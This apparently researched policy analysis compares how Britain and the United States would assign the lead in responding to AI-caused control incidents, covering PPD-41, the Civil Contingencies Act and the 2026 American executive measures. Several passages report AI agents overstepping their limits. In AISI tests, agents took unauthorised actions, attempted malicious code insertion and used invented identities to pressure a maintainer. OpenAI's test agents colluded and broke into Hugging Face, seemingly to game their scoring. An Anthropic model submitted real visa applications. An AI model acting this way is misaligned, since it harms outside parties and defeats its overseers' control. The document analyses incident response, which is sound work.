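A control incident affecting several sectors would be one of those cases. The fallback rule suits its first hours fairly well, because the response can begin before anyone decides whether the event is a cyberattack, a software failure or something new. Australia's default lead for a novel hazard is its emergency management agency, while Britain's is the Cabinet Office, which works directly for the Prime Minister and so can probably get other ministries to cooperate more easily. The Cabinet Office also has staff who watch for crises around the clock.

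But the rule assigns a lead only after an emergency has begun. It doesn't require anyone to write a plan for AI-caused incidents, rehearse it or find out which engineer to call at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). It also depends on somebody recognising the emergency. If the Medicare breach had happened in Britain, a department that rated it low impact would have had no reason to ask the Cabinet Office who should lead.

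### The Covid-19 Inquiry's objection

The public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic questioned whether any single department can lead in the largest emergencies. The health department was the lead department for infectious diseases when the virus arrived, but the pandemic also closed schools, businesses and borders, which other ministries were responsible for. In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies, which affect nearly every part of government and society, and give the Cabinet Office the lead instead.

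Ministers compromised by keeping the lead departments but giving the Cabinet Office a greater role beside them, as Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* when the new Amber Book came out. Under this manual, the Cabinet Office has a leadership role in the response to a whole-system crisis and shares responsibility for planning with the department that owns the risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025) repeated in July that the Cabinet Office would lead "alongside" the lead department on the most serious risks.

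The government has since done some of the work this requires. The UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* reports that the Cabinet Office, with help from the lead departments, drafted an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk. It also merged its long-term resilience staff with its crisis staff in 2025, piloted independent panels to scrutinise plans for whole-system emergencies, and ran the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The Cabinet Office's follow-up a year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), defended the lead department model on the grounds that it keeps accountability clear and puts the people with the most relevant expertise, relationships and levers in charge.

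That defence is reasonable for a flood or a power cut. The Cabinet Office cannot employ specialists in every hazard, and a department that works with energy companies every day will know whom to call. The Inquiry's position is stronger for emergencies that affect everyone, because a health department has little influence over schools or borders. The compromise has two leaders, so it matters a great deal who does what, but the document meant to explain this is late. The government promised to publish its expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025. In July 2026 it gave the date as autumn, and the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) gave it as October to December. ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* reports that on 16 November the National Resilience Committee called the government's plans outdated and asked for a cabinet minister dedicated to resilience.

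The compromise is weak on AI because the Cabinet Office shares the planning with the department that owns the risk, and no department publicly owns the risk of a large-scale AI-caused incident. The Inquiry's version would have made the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for all whole-system emergencies, whether or not another department owned the risk. The Cabinet Office would still have had to recognise that AI could cause such an emergency, but it could not have left the planning to others.

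### What ministers have said about AI

Early in 2026, ministers answered two parliamentary questions about loss of control over AI. One was whether the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks, would include it. Dan Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office on 25 February that the 2025 register treated AI as a "chronic risk" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the science department kept its own register of AI risks, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

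The government uses "chronic" for long-term problems, such as climate change, that gradually wear down the economy or security, and it generally deals with them through policy rather than emergency plans. For an acute risk, a lead department assesses how likely a worst-case scenario is over the next two to five years and prepares for that scenario. By treating AI as chronic, the government has recognised the danger without giving any department the duty to plan for a sudden incident. The science department's own register shows that somebody is assessing the risk, which is one of a lead department's duties, but assessment alone does not produce a contingency plan.

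The other question was directly about the mechanisms that coordinated preparations for loss of control across government. The junior science minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), named none in his written answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence*. He described research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems acting as their operators intend. He also said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. His answer covered understanding and preventing loss of control, but not who would take charge if it happened.

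In July 2026, the government added seven risks to the register. One is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 (Defence Online, 2026). Planning for it should also help with a malfunction in a widely used AI model. None of the additions the Cabinet Office names in its account of the changes to the register is an AI-caused incident. Every risk behind the register has a lead department, but the public list of leads dates from 2023 and has no separate entry for digital resilience failure, so it doesn't show which department leads on it.

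AI then rose quickly up the political agenda. By September, Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports that the government that month rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords for a last-resort power to shut down an AI system, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". On 12 October, Narayan cited the Medicare breach and said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's cyber defences would fail too.

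In that speech he also announced the closest thing yet to a planning duty. DCMS, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute would together develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The announcement included neither a lead organisation nor a deadline. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package had no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

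After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and promised a national cyber plan for 9 December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee is meant to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks. It could easily choose a lead department for AI-caused incidents, since this needs no new law, but Downing Street did not include that among its tasks.

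### When the government's own experts run the agent

The AI Security Institute had control incidents of its own in July 2026, while testing advanced agents on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people outside the exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm and disclosed the episode on 4 August, according to the Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

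The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary AI products fail. By October the institute had described stronger network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs.

The incidents were small, but they show a problem with relying on one expert body. If a company's agent attacked a hospital, the institute would be the obvious organisation to check the company's explanation. In July, however, the institute was the operator, and it held the records of what the agents had done. It reported openly on its own conduct, and nothing suggests that it hid anything. But if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and it had spread to thousands of companies, the lead department would have depended on the organisation that caused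 the incident for most of its technical information.

Under the Amber Book, if a body's duties as a regulator prevent it from doing everything expected of a lead department, the Cabinet Office finds a more suitable one. The manual could extend this rule to conflicts that arise when a department's own agency was running the AI system. The NCSC could then examine the evidence, although it would probably still need the institute's staff to explain how the models behave. The October announcement makes this change more pressing because it involves the institute in planning the response to this kind of incident.

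### When emergency regulations would be available

If existing law does not allow the government to stop an incident, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets it make temporary regulations with the force of law. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. The emergency must have occurred, be under way or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary and urgently needed, and ministers must have reason to think that existing legislation would be too slow or not effective enough.

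A large-scale incident caused by AI could meet this definition through its effects. Under the Act, damage to human welfare includes sufficiently serious disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, or to communications, transport or health services. If an AI agent stopped payments across the country, the incident would therefore qualify, whatever the agent's operator had intended. The government could also act before the damage occurred, provided the emergency was imminent.

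Other control incidents would not qualify. For example, a model might copy itself from a developer's systems to rented servers in Britain and then do nothing visible. The security ground would not apply, because an AI agent acting without instructions is neither war nor terrorism. Ministers would have to show that serious harm to people or the environment was about to happen, when even the developer might not know what the model would do next. The same difficulty would arise if criminals stole a powerful model but had not yet used it.

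When the conditions are met, regulations could in principle require a British data centre to disconnect particular servers. Lord Clement-Jones, whose proposed shutdown power the government rejected, argued that ministers lacked a "clear" power to direct an emergency shutdown. He has a point, because the Act is written in general terms and officials would have to draft the order during the crisis. British regulations would also do little about servers abroad.

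According to the UK government, the Act also requires an emergency coordinator for each English region where the regulations apply, and for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland if they apply there. Territorial coordinators make sense for a flood in one part of the country, but are less obviously useful against an AI agent that runs in one data centre and affects systems everywhere. The lead department drafts the regulations, so if an incident had no lead department, the Cabinet Office would first have to find one or draft the regulations itself. A review of the Act is due to report in March 2027, and the government has asked emergency planners and responders for evidence on what to change.

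## How the United States assigns the lead for cyberattacks, nuclear releases and outbreaks

For cyberattacks, the United States divides the response into tasks and gives each to a different agency, so several leads work at once, whereas Australia and Britain try to name one lead body for each hazard. For a nuclear or radiological release, the lead depends mostly on who owns or licenses the material. In an outbreak, the health department deals with the disease while the FBI looks for anyone who may have caused it. Federal agencies would probably rely on these older arrangements in the first hours of an AI-caused incident.

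The cyberattack rules come closest to fitting a large-scale AI incident. President Obama issued them in July 2016 as Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), an order to federal agencies on how to respond together.

### Which incidents PPD-41 covers

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. As in Australia, the event doesn't have to involve an attacker. So if a government department's own AI agent deleted thousands of benefit claims, that would seem to be a cyber incident. Britain's published summary leaves open whether such a case would count.

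As in Australia, a chatbot that helped somebody design a pathogen would fall outside the definition. A model that copied itself onto rented servers is harder to classify. The servers would keep working normally, so to fit the copying under the definition, officials would have to treat it as a leak of the developer's confidential weights.

Most of the arrangements apply only to a "significant" cyber incident, one that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials can therefore act on likely harm before it happens. The inclusion of public confidence and foreign relations would have helped in a case like the Medicare breach. An American official could have argued that an AI company's agent inside a government health website was likely to harm public confidence, whatever it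 had read there, though the argument might not have succeeded.

Even below that threshold, the federal agency that first learns of a cyber incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. Services Australia took four days to do so. The American rule sets no deadline, so a cautious agency could still take a day or two, and the rule does not apply to companies.

### Four lines of effort

Under PPD-41, agencies work on three "lines of effort" at once, with a fourth if the victim is itself a federal agency:

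| Line of effort | Who leads | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | The Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint cyber task force | Investigating, collecting evidence, finding who is behind the incident and disrupting them |
| Asset response | The Department of Homeland Security, now through its cyber agency, CISA | Helping victims protect their systems and warning others at risk |
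| Intelligence support | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Building a shared picture of the threat and finding gaps in it |
| Affected entity | The agency that was hit | Keeping its own services running and informing the people affected |

PPD-41 divides the work roughly between stopping the source of an incident and handling the damage, rather than assigning a lead by cause or by effect. Its great advantage, and the feature most worth carrying over to AI, is that agencies can start work in parallel without first classifying the incident. If an AI agent wrecked a hospital chain's booking system, CISA could help the hospitals while the FBI was still working out whether the cause was ransomware, a bad update or a malfunctioning agent.

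Threat response would fit a control incident awkwardly, because the FBI's usual task is to find an adversary. Investigators might instead trace the intrusion to a well-known company in San Francisco whose engineers had given an AI agent a harmless task and had not expected it to break in anywhere. The FBI could still help, since threat response includes steps to reduce the immediate danger. But because PPD-41 gives no agency any new legal power, the FBI would depend on the company's cooperation or a court order to see the AI agent's records or stop it.

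The directive's treatment of affected companies would fail when a company's own AI system caused the incident. When a cyber incident hits a private company, the government normally leaves it to manage the consequences for its own business. Federal responders also protect details of the incident and "generally will defer to affected entities" in notifying other companies and the public. That is sensible when the company is a victim, since firms would stop calling the FBI if each call led to a press release. But suppose an agent escapes its developer's test environment and breaks into three other firms. The developer can fairly claim to be an affected entity, since the agent got out of its systems too, and it would then have a strong say in when the public learns what its product did. The directive allows the government to issue a statement when it has a significant interest in doing so, but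 officials would have to use that exception against a company whose help they need.

### Coordinating without a commander

In a significant incident, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group coordinates the three or four lead agencies. It is a temporary body that normally consists of those agencies and the departments responsible for the affected sectors. The Treasury would join for a bank outage, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services for a hospital outage. The group can also include state governments, foreign counterparts and private companies, so a frontier developer or a cloud provider could join.

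Committees of the National Security Council can order the group to form, as can the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials from the departments and intelligence agencies. A request from any two agencies that normally attend that committee is also enough. Finally, the group must form when a significant incident, whatever its cause, affects a company on a government list of critical infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. This requirement covers only listed companies. If an AI agent disrupted many small clinics, none of them large enough to be listed, the group would form only if officials ordered or requested it.

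The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the group many jobs, including setting response and recovery priorities, sharing intelligence and keeping public statements consistent. If an incident also has physical effects, the group joins with whichever body is managing those. The group does not command the agencies, which keep control of their own people and equipment. Disputes that the group cannot settle go up to the Cyber Response Group, then to the deputies of the cabinet secretaries and then to the secretaries in the Principals Committee.

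This could be too slow for a decision that has to be made in an hour. CISA and the health department might disagree over when to disconnect the forty hospitals' data centre, while the FBI might ask for the machines to stay on to preserve evidence. None of the three can overrule the others, and the data centre's owner can ignore all of them unless somebody finds a legal power to compel it.

The annex does have a rule for restarting systems, but it covers only the government's own civilian networks. The agency that owns a system decides when to switch it back on. If the incident has hit several agencies or a public service, the budget office and the lead agencies for threat and asset response first give the owner a joint written recommendation, which the owner can reject. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early suggests that the owner should not have the final say in a control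 incident, because one agency that restarts too soon could let the agent back into everyone else's systems.

The annex also contains planning duties that many countries lack even for cyberattacks. Each participating agency had 90 days to write procedures for an incident too large for its normal staff, and had to name a trained senior executive to represent it in a coordination group. The Cyber Response Group receives a review within 30 days after each coordination group dissolves. Agencies must rehearse, and must correct their plans in light of the review. These duties would suit AI-caused incidents well with almost no change in wording.

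### The severity scale

Federal cyber centres drew up a common scale under PPD-41, from 0 to 5, so that different agencies would not rate the same incident differently. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* of 2016 explains that a rating should convey how urgently to respond, how senior the officials in charge should be and how much to spend. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describe the levels by their likely impact:

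| Level | Likely impact |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4, Severe | Significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties is likely |
| 3, High | Demonstrable impact on the same interests is likely |
| 2, Medium | Some impact is possible |
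| 1, Low | Impact is unlikely |
| 0, Baseline | Unconfirmed or inconsequential event |

An incident becomes significant at Level 3. At Level 2, agencies may use some of the coordinating arrangements if the response is large enough to need them.

*Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), objected that the directive came with no standard method for placing an incident on the scale. CISA now calculates a score from the details that agencies report, which answers part of the complaint. The rest of the complaint matters more for AI because, according to CISSM, the scale suggests judging severity by the actions observed and their intended consequences, as well as by scope and size. In a control incident, nobody intended the consequences. Officials could ask what the agent was trying to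 achieve, but if it was trying to get a statistic about skin medicines, for example, they still wouldn't know how far it would go to get it.

The scale also measures harm rather than warning signs. If an agent broke out of a test environment, touched nothing important and stopped, the incident would probably rate Level 1, even though it might be the first evidence that a widely used model does this. A scale for AI-caused incidents would need a second way to reach Level 3, based on what the system has shown it can do and whether anyone can stop it.

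### Whether the directive is still in force

PPD-41 is probably still in force, but the White House has had it under review. *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported in December 2025 that officials would re-examine the directive once President Trump's new cyber strategy came out. It cited four anonymous people familiar with the matter, who warned that the plans might change. The strategy, released on 6 March 2026, did not settle PPD-41's status, since it is a high-level document without legal or operational details (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A 2026 presidential memorandum rescinded two older directives on the security of military and intelligence systems, but not PPD-41. No public order seems to have revoked or replaced it.

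The plan for carrying out PPD-41 appears to be outdated. The directive required the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a national cyber incident response plan within 180 days, and the government published one in 2016. The Biden administration's 2023 cyber strategy called for an update, partly because the original predated CISA. In December 2024 CISA published its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), and it later extended the comment period to 14 February 2025, nearly four weeks after Trump took office. No final version appears to have followed.

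The United States has a ten-year-old plan and a 42-page draft that no administration has adopted. The draft applies from Level 2 upwards and covers only "the cyber component" of an incident, leaving damaged equipment, closed hospitals and frightened people to other processes. A national response to an AI-caused incident would therefore need at least two plans from the start. CISA warned that the draft was not a step-by-step manual and planned further documents for specific kinds of incident, for which AI would have been an obvious subject.

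A 2022 law will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, but only once CISA issues a final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026. The rule's final scope is unknown, but it would mostly bring in reports from victims. Victims see an outage or an intrusion, while the developer may be the only one who knows that its agent was responsible.

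### Fewer people to do the work

CISA leads asset response with a much smaller staff than it had when its experts wrote the draft plan. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reported that, according to figures given at a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. That is close to a third of the agency. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports, citing an internal memo from 2025, that virtually all of CISA's senior officials had left.

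The White House has since changed course. On 25 November it announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to hire over 400 more. The total is about the number that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June the agency needed, although he thought finding them could take a year. In September, around 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances. New staff also need time to learn whom to contact at power companies.

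An AI-caused incident that hit several sectors would strain CISA more than an ordinary attack on one company, because its staff would have to help all the victims while talking to the developer. The agency's new strategy could make this harder. *CISA 2030*, published on 26 October 2026, includes the sentence "We will deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which quotes it from a Nextgov report. An all-hazards approach prepares for the loss of a service whatever the cause. CISA wants to focus instead on the most important infrastructure and on driving out adversaries. That may be the right use of a depleted staff against Chinese hackers, but it is poorly suited to an incident without an adversary.

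Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) reports that, under the strategy, CISA will lead national analysis and coordination on securing new technologies, including "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI. Securing AI systems against attack is a different job from responding when one of them causes harm, but the same staff would probably have to do both.

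The White House is also moving its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The move will include the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead that office. The White House has given no completion date. Since disputes under PPD-41 end up in White House committees, an incident during the move could reach officials whose committee assignments are not yet settled.

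### Nuclear and radiological releases

For radioactive material, a federal plan from 2016, the Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex (revised in 2023), assigns the lead largely by ownership. If a caesium capsule that a hospital uses for cancer treatment leaks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads the federal response, because the hospital holds the capsule under a licence from the commission or from a state that regulates on its behalf. The Department of Energy or the military leads if it owns the material. If somebody finds the capsule in a scrapyard and nobody can tell whose it is, the Environmental Protection Agency leads, or the Coast Guard in some coastal areas.

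If a terrorist steals the capsule and builds a dirty bomb, the FBI leads the investigation and the search for the culprits. The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the wider federal response, usually through FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Specialists, mostly from the Department of Energy, measure the radiation and help whichever agency is in charge. Which agency leads depends on cause, ownership and intent, but officials chose a lead for each combination in advance, and a duty officer can look it up.

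The scrapyard rule would also work well for AI. Stolen or published model weights are the closest AI equivalent of an orphan capsule, because they can do harm long after their owner has lost control of them, and responders may not know where they came from. Assigning a default lead in advance for AI systems of unknown origin would prevent an argument over who is in charge during an incident.

The licensing rule would fail for AI because no federal agency licenses frontier models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows in advance who holds dangerous material, has inspected the site and can order the operator to stop. No agency has that relationship with an AI developer. Unlike a radioactive capsule, which can be in only one place, a model can run in a thousand data centres under a thousand customers' accounts, so the developer, the cloud provider and the customer could all count as owners.

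### Outbreaks

The Biological Incident Annex, the companion plan for disease, makes the Department of Health and Human Services the lead for public health and medical care, whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. If anyone suspects a crime, the FBI leads the criminal investigation, but the department does not have to hand over its own lead, whereas the British health department would hand over to the Home Office.

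The difference matters because intent is often unclear at first. When a photo editor in Florida fell ill with inhaled anthrax in October 2001, the health secretary said publicly that the man had drunk from a stream. Somebody was in fact mailing anthrax spores to news organisations and senators. The FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later developed a way to investigate such cases together. Agents and epidemiologists interview patients jointly and share what they learn, so neither has to wait for the other to decide what kind of event it is.

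Joint investigation is the feature that plans for AI incidents should copy. An FBI agent and an AI evaluation specialist could question the developer's engineers together, the agent to find a culprit and the specialist to find out why the model acted as it did. In Australia, for more than a week, nobody was responsible for finding out why the model acted as it did.

The health department can lead on both handling the damage and stopping the spread of a disease because doctors do both when they isolate and treat patients. This would not carry over to an AI-caused incident, where the people who can stop the model and the people who can keep a hospital open work in different organisations and have usually never met. The arrangement has limits even for disease. In March 2020, FEMA replaced the health department as the lead for the federal response to Covid-19, once the problem had become one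 of supplies and logistics across the whole country. Britain's Covid inquiry said something similar about Britain's own health department.

In December 2022, Congress tried to fix the coordination problem for pandemics by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the White House. It did so by statute so that a president could not simply disband the office, as had happened to earlier teams. OPPR advises the president and coordinates preparation across the departments. It opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. After the change of administration in January 2025, its staff left and the White House appointed no director to replace Friedrichs that year, though the law remained in force. Several proposals for an AI planning office use OPPR as their model. Its history shows that Congress can require an office to exist but has much less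 control over whether anybody works there.

### Planning for catastrophes as such

All these arrangements are organised by type of hazard, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, defines its scope by the size of the disaster. It covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies.

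The Act places the duties on the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of FEMA. The secretary had to report to Congress by December 2023 on the risks over the next 30 years, and must report again every ten years. The department must also add an annex to the federal government's operational plans, containing a strategy for keeping the population safe and supplied in a catastrophe. It must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of completing the annex.

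RAND published its assessment for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. AI was one of the six hazards it covered. RAND's researchers treated AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear war, more likely or worse. They also considered that it might destabilise institutions and infrastructure or leave people with less control over important decisions. They judged that the risk was growing but was too uncertain to quantify, unlike the risk from asteroids. That was reasonable in 2024, before an AI agent had broken into a government website by itself.

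The next two steps would have produced a contingency plan, but the department does not appear to have published the annex or announced the exercise in the year after the assessment. FEMA was occupied with its own problems in 2025. It went through three acting heads, lost many experienced managers, and spent the year under review by a presidential council while Trump talked of abolishing it.

The annex would be useful in an AI incident because it has to provide for food, water and medical care in a catastrophe of any origin. Local officials could use it on the first day of an AI-caused blackout without knowing that AI was involved. But the ten-year cycle is too slow for AI. Congress would get its next assessment of AI in the 2030s, when the models that RAND considered will be obsolete.

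The White House may get there sooner through a National Risk Register. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing one, with CISA supplying data on infrastructure. If the register listed AI-caused incidents as a separate risk, it would go further than the British one, but someone would still have to require a named agency to write the plan.

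## The Hugging Face attack and the American AI arrangements of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers to download. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so it was a control incident, though for Hugging Face it was also an ordinary cyber incident. Private organisations did almost all of the publicly known work on the incident. The Trump administration had issued an executive order on AI security in June, and in the autumn it added an accord with AI companies, a task force and voluntary practices. Each of these assigns tasks for before or after an incident, but none names a body to lead the response.

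### Who acted in July

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face told the public about it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, as it explained in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). So for at least four days Hugging Face was dealing with the damage while the only company that could stop the agents did not know they were its own.

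More federal staff might not have shortened those four days, because the evidence about the source was in OpenAI's records. But a lead body could have asked every large developer at once whether they recognized the activity. Hugging Face had no authority to demand an answer from any of them.

OpenAI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In the American case a nonprofit explained the model's behaviour, a job that nobody had in Australia. METR presumably relied on records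 that only OpenAI held, and it could not have compelled the company to hand them over.

No federal agency appears to have taken a public lead. Under PPD-41, the presidential directive that divides a cyber response among agencies, the FBI would look for the attacker and CISA would help the victim, and either may have done so without announcing it. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. Two other officials tried to establish responsibility weeks or months after the response was over. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI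 over attacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

OpenAI, which had caused the incident, also decided for itself when to resume training. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause may well have been long enough.

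OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more cases of agents breaking out of their tests. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the breakout.

### The executive order of June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, less than six weeks before the attack. The order deals mostly with preventing cyberattacks, and different agencies are in charge of its two main schemes.

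The Treasury leads the first scheme, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let intruders in. AI models can now find many such flaws, and companies and agencies that scan the same software may duplicate each other's work or overwhelm the people who have to repair it. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that the flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the fixes. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The Treasury had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse in consultation with CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified systems.

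The other scheme is a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design it together, but the director of the NSA decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA therefore comes closest to leading the review. A developer can ask whether the review covers a model under development, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence.

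The review scheme would probably not have prevented the July attack. The agencies had until 1 August to design it. The access period is also tied to a model's release, whereas OpenAI's agents were taking part in the company's own test. A developer could have volunteered the model earlier but was not required to.

The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The offences it lists mostly depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are much harder to apply to a company whose agents attacked somebody without instructions than to a criminal using a capable model.

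The order assigns no lead for responding to an AI-caused incident, and it disrupted the agency with the most relevant expertise, the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some of their colleagues complained that the order had asked a new group to do work the centre was already doing. The centre's staff kept testing models internally, so the government kept their expertise. But in an incident, responders would need to know whether to call the centre or the NSA, and by June officials were arguing about which of the two was in charge of evaluation.

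### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day made "super intelligence", or SI, the executive branch's official term for AI. Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a sign that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

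The companies promised to track what their models can do through strong internal controls, create teams for this, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from December, the companies have committed to having the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

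Under these promises, responders would have a team to call at each company during an incident, and an auditor who already knew the systems could check the company's account of what went wrong. But the accord assigns the work to the companies, and Trump calls it only "morally binding". If a company refused to let its auditor talk to the FBI, the government could not enforce the accord against it.

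### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

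Two of the Force's tasks directly concern incidents. It must review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other failures, and recommend how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its recommendations are due after 120 days, which means about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or 12 February if it began when the Force adopted the charter, as Stan counts it (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

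Michael is assigned to design a process for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. This is the most useful part of the Force's work for incident response, since the Australian case shows what happens when a developer has nowhere suitable to write. He told the Force on 12 November that he had made progress on national reporting standards, but the process still seemed unfinished by early December.

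The Force may also have something close to a planning duty. An opinion piece in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, quotes Clayton's responsibilities as including "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". It is doubtful that this would produce a contingency plan for control incidents. "Enabled" suggests a person using AI to do harm, such as a foreign hacker, so a planner could reasonably leave out an AI agent that nobody had instructed.

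None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies investigate cyberattacks and help the victims. Clayton's office supports those agencies with intelligence. Other officials attend the Force's meetings, and Cairncross and Clayton run a working group on the accord, but the Force in its present form is better suited to making policy than to running a response.

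### The visa applications

The Force soon had a case from Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival. Anthropic had asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and found that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

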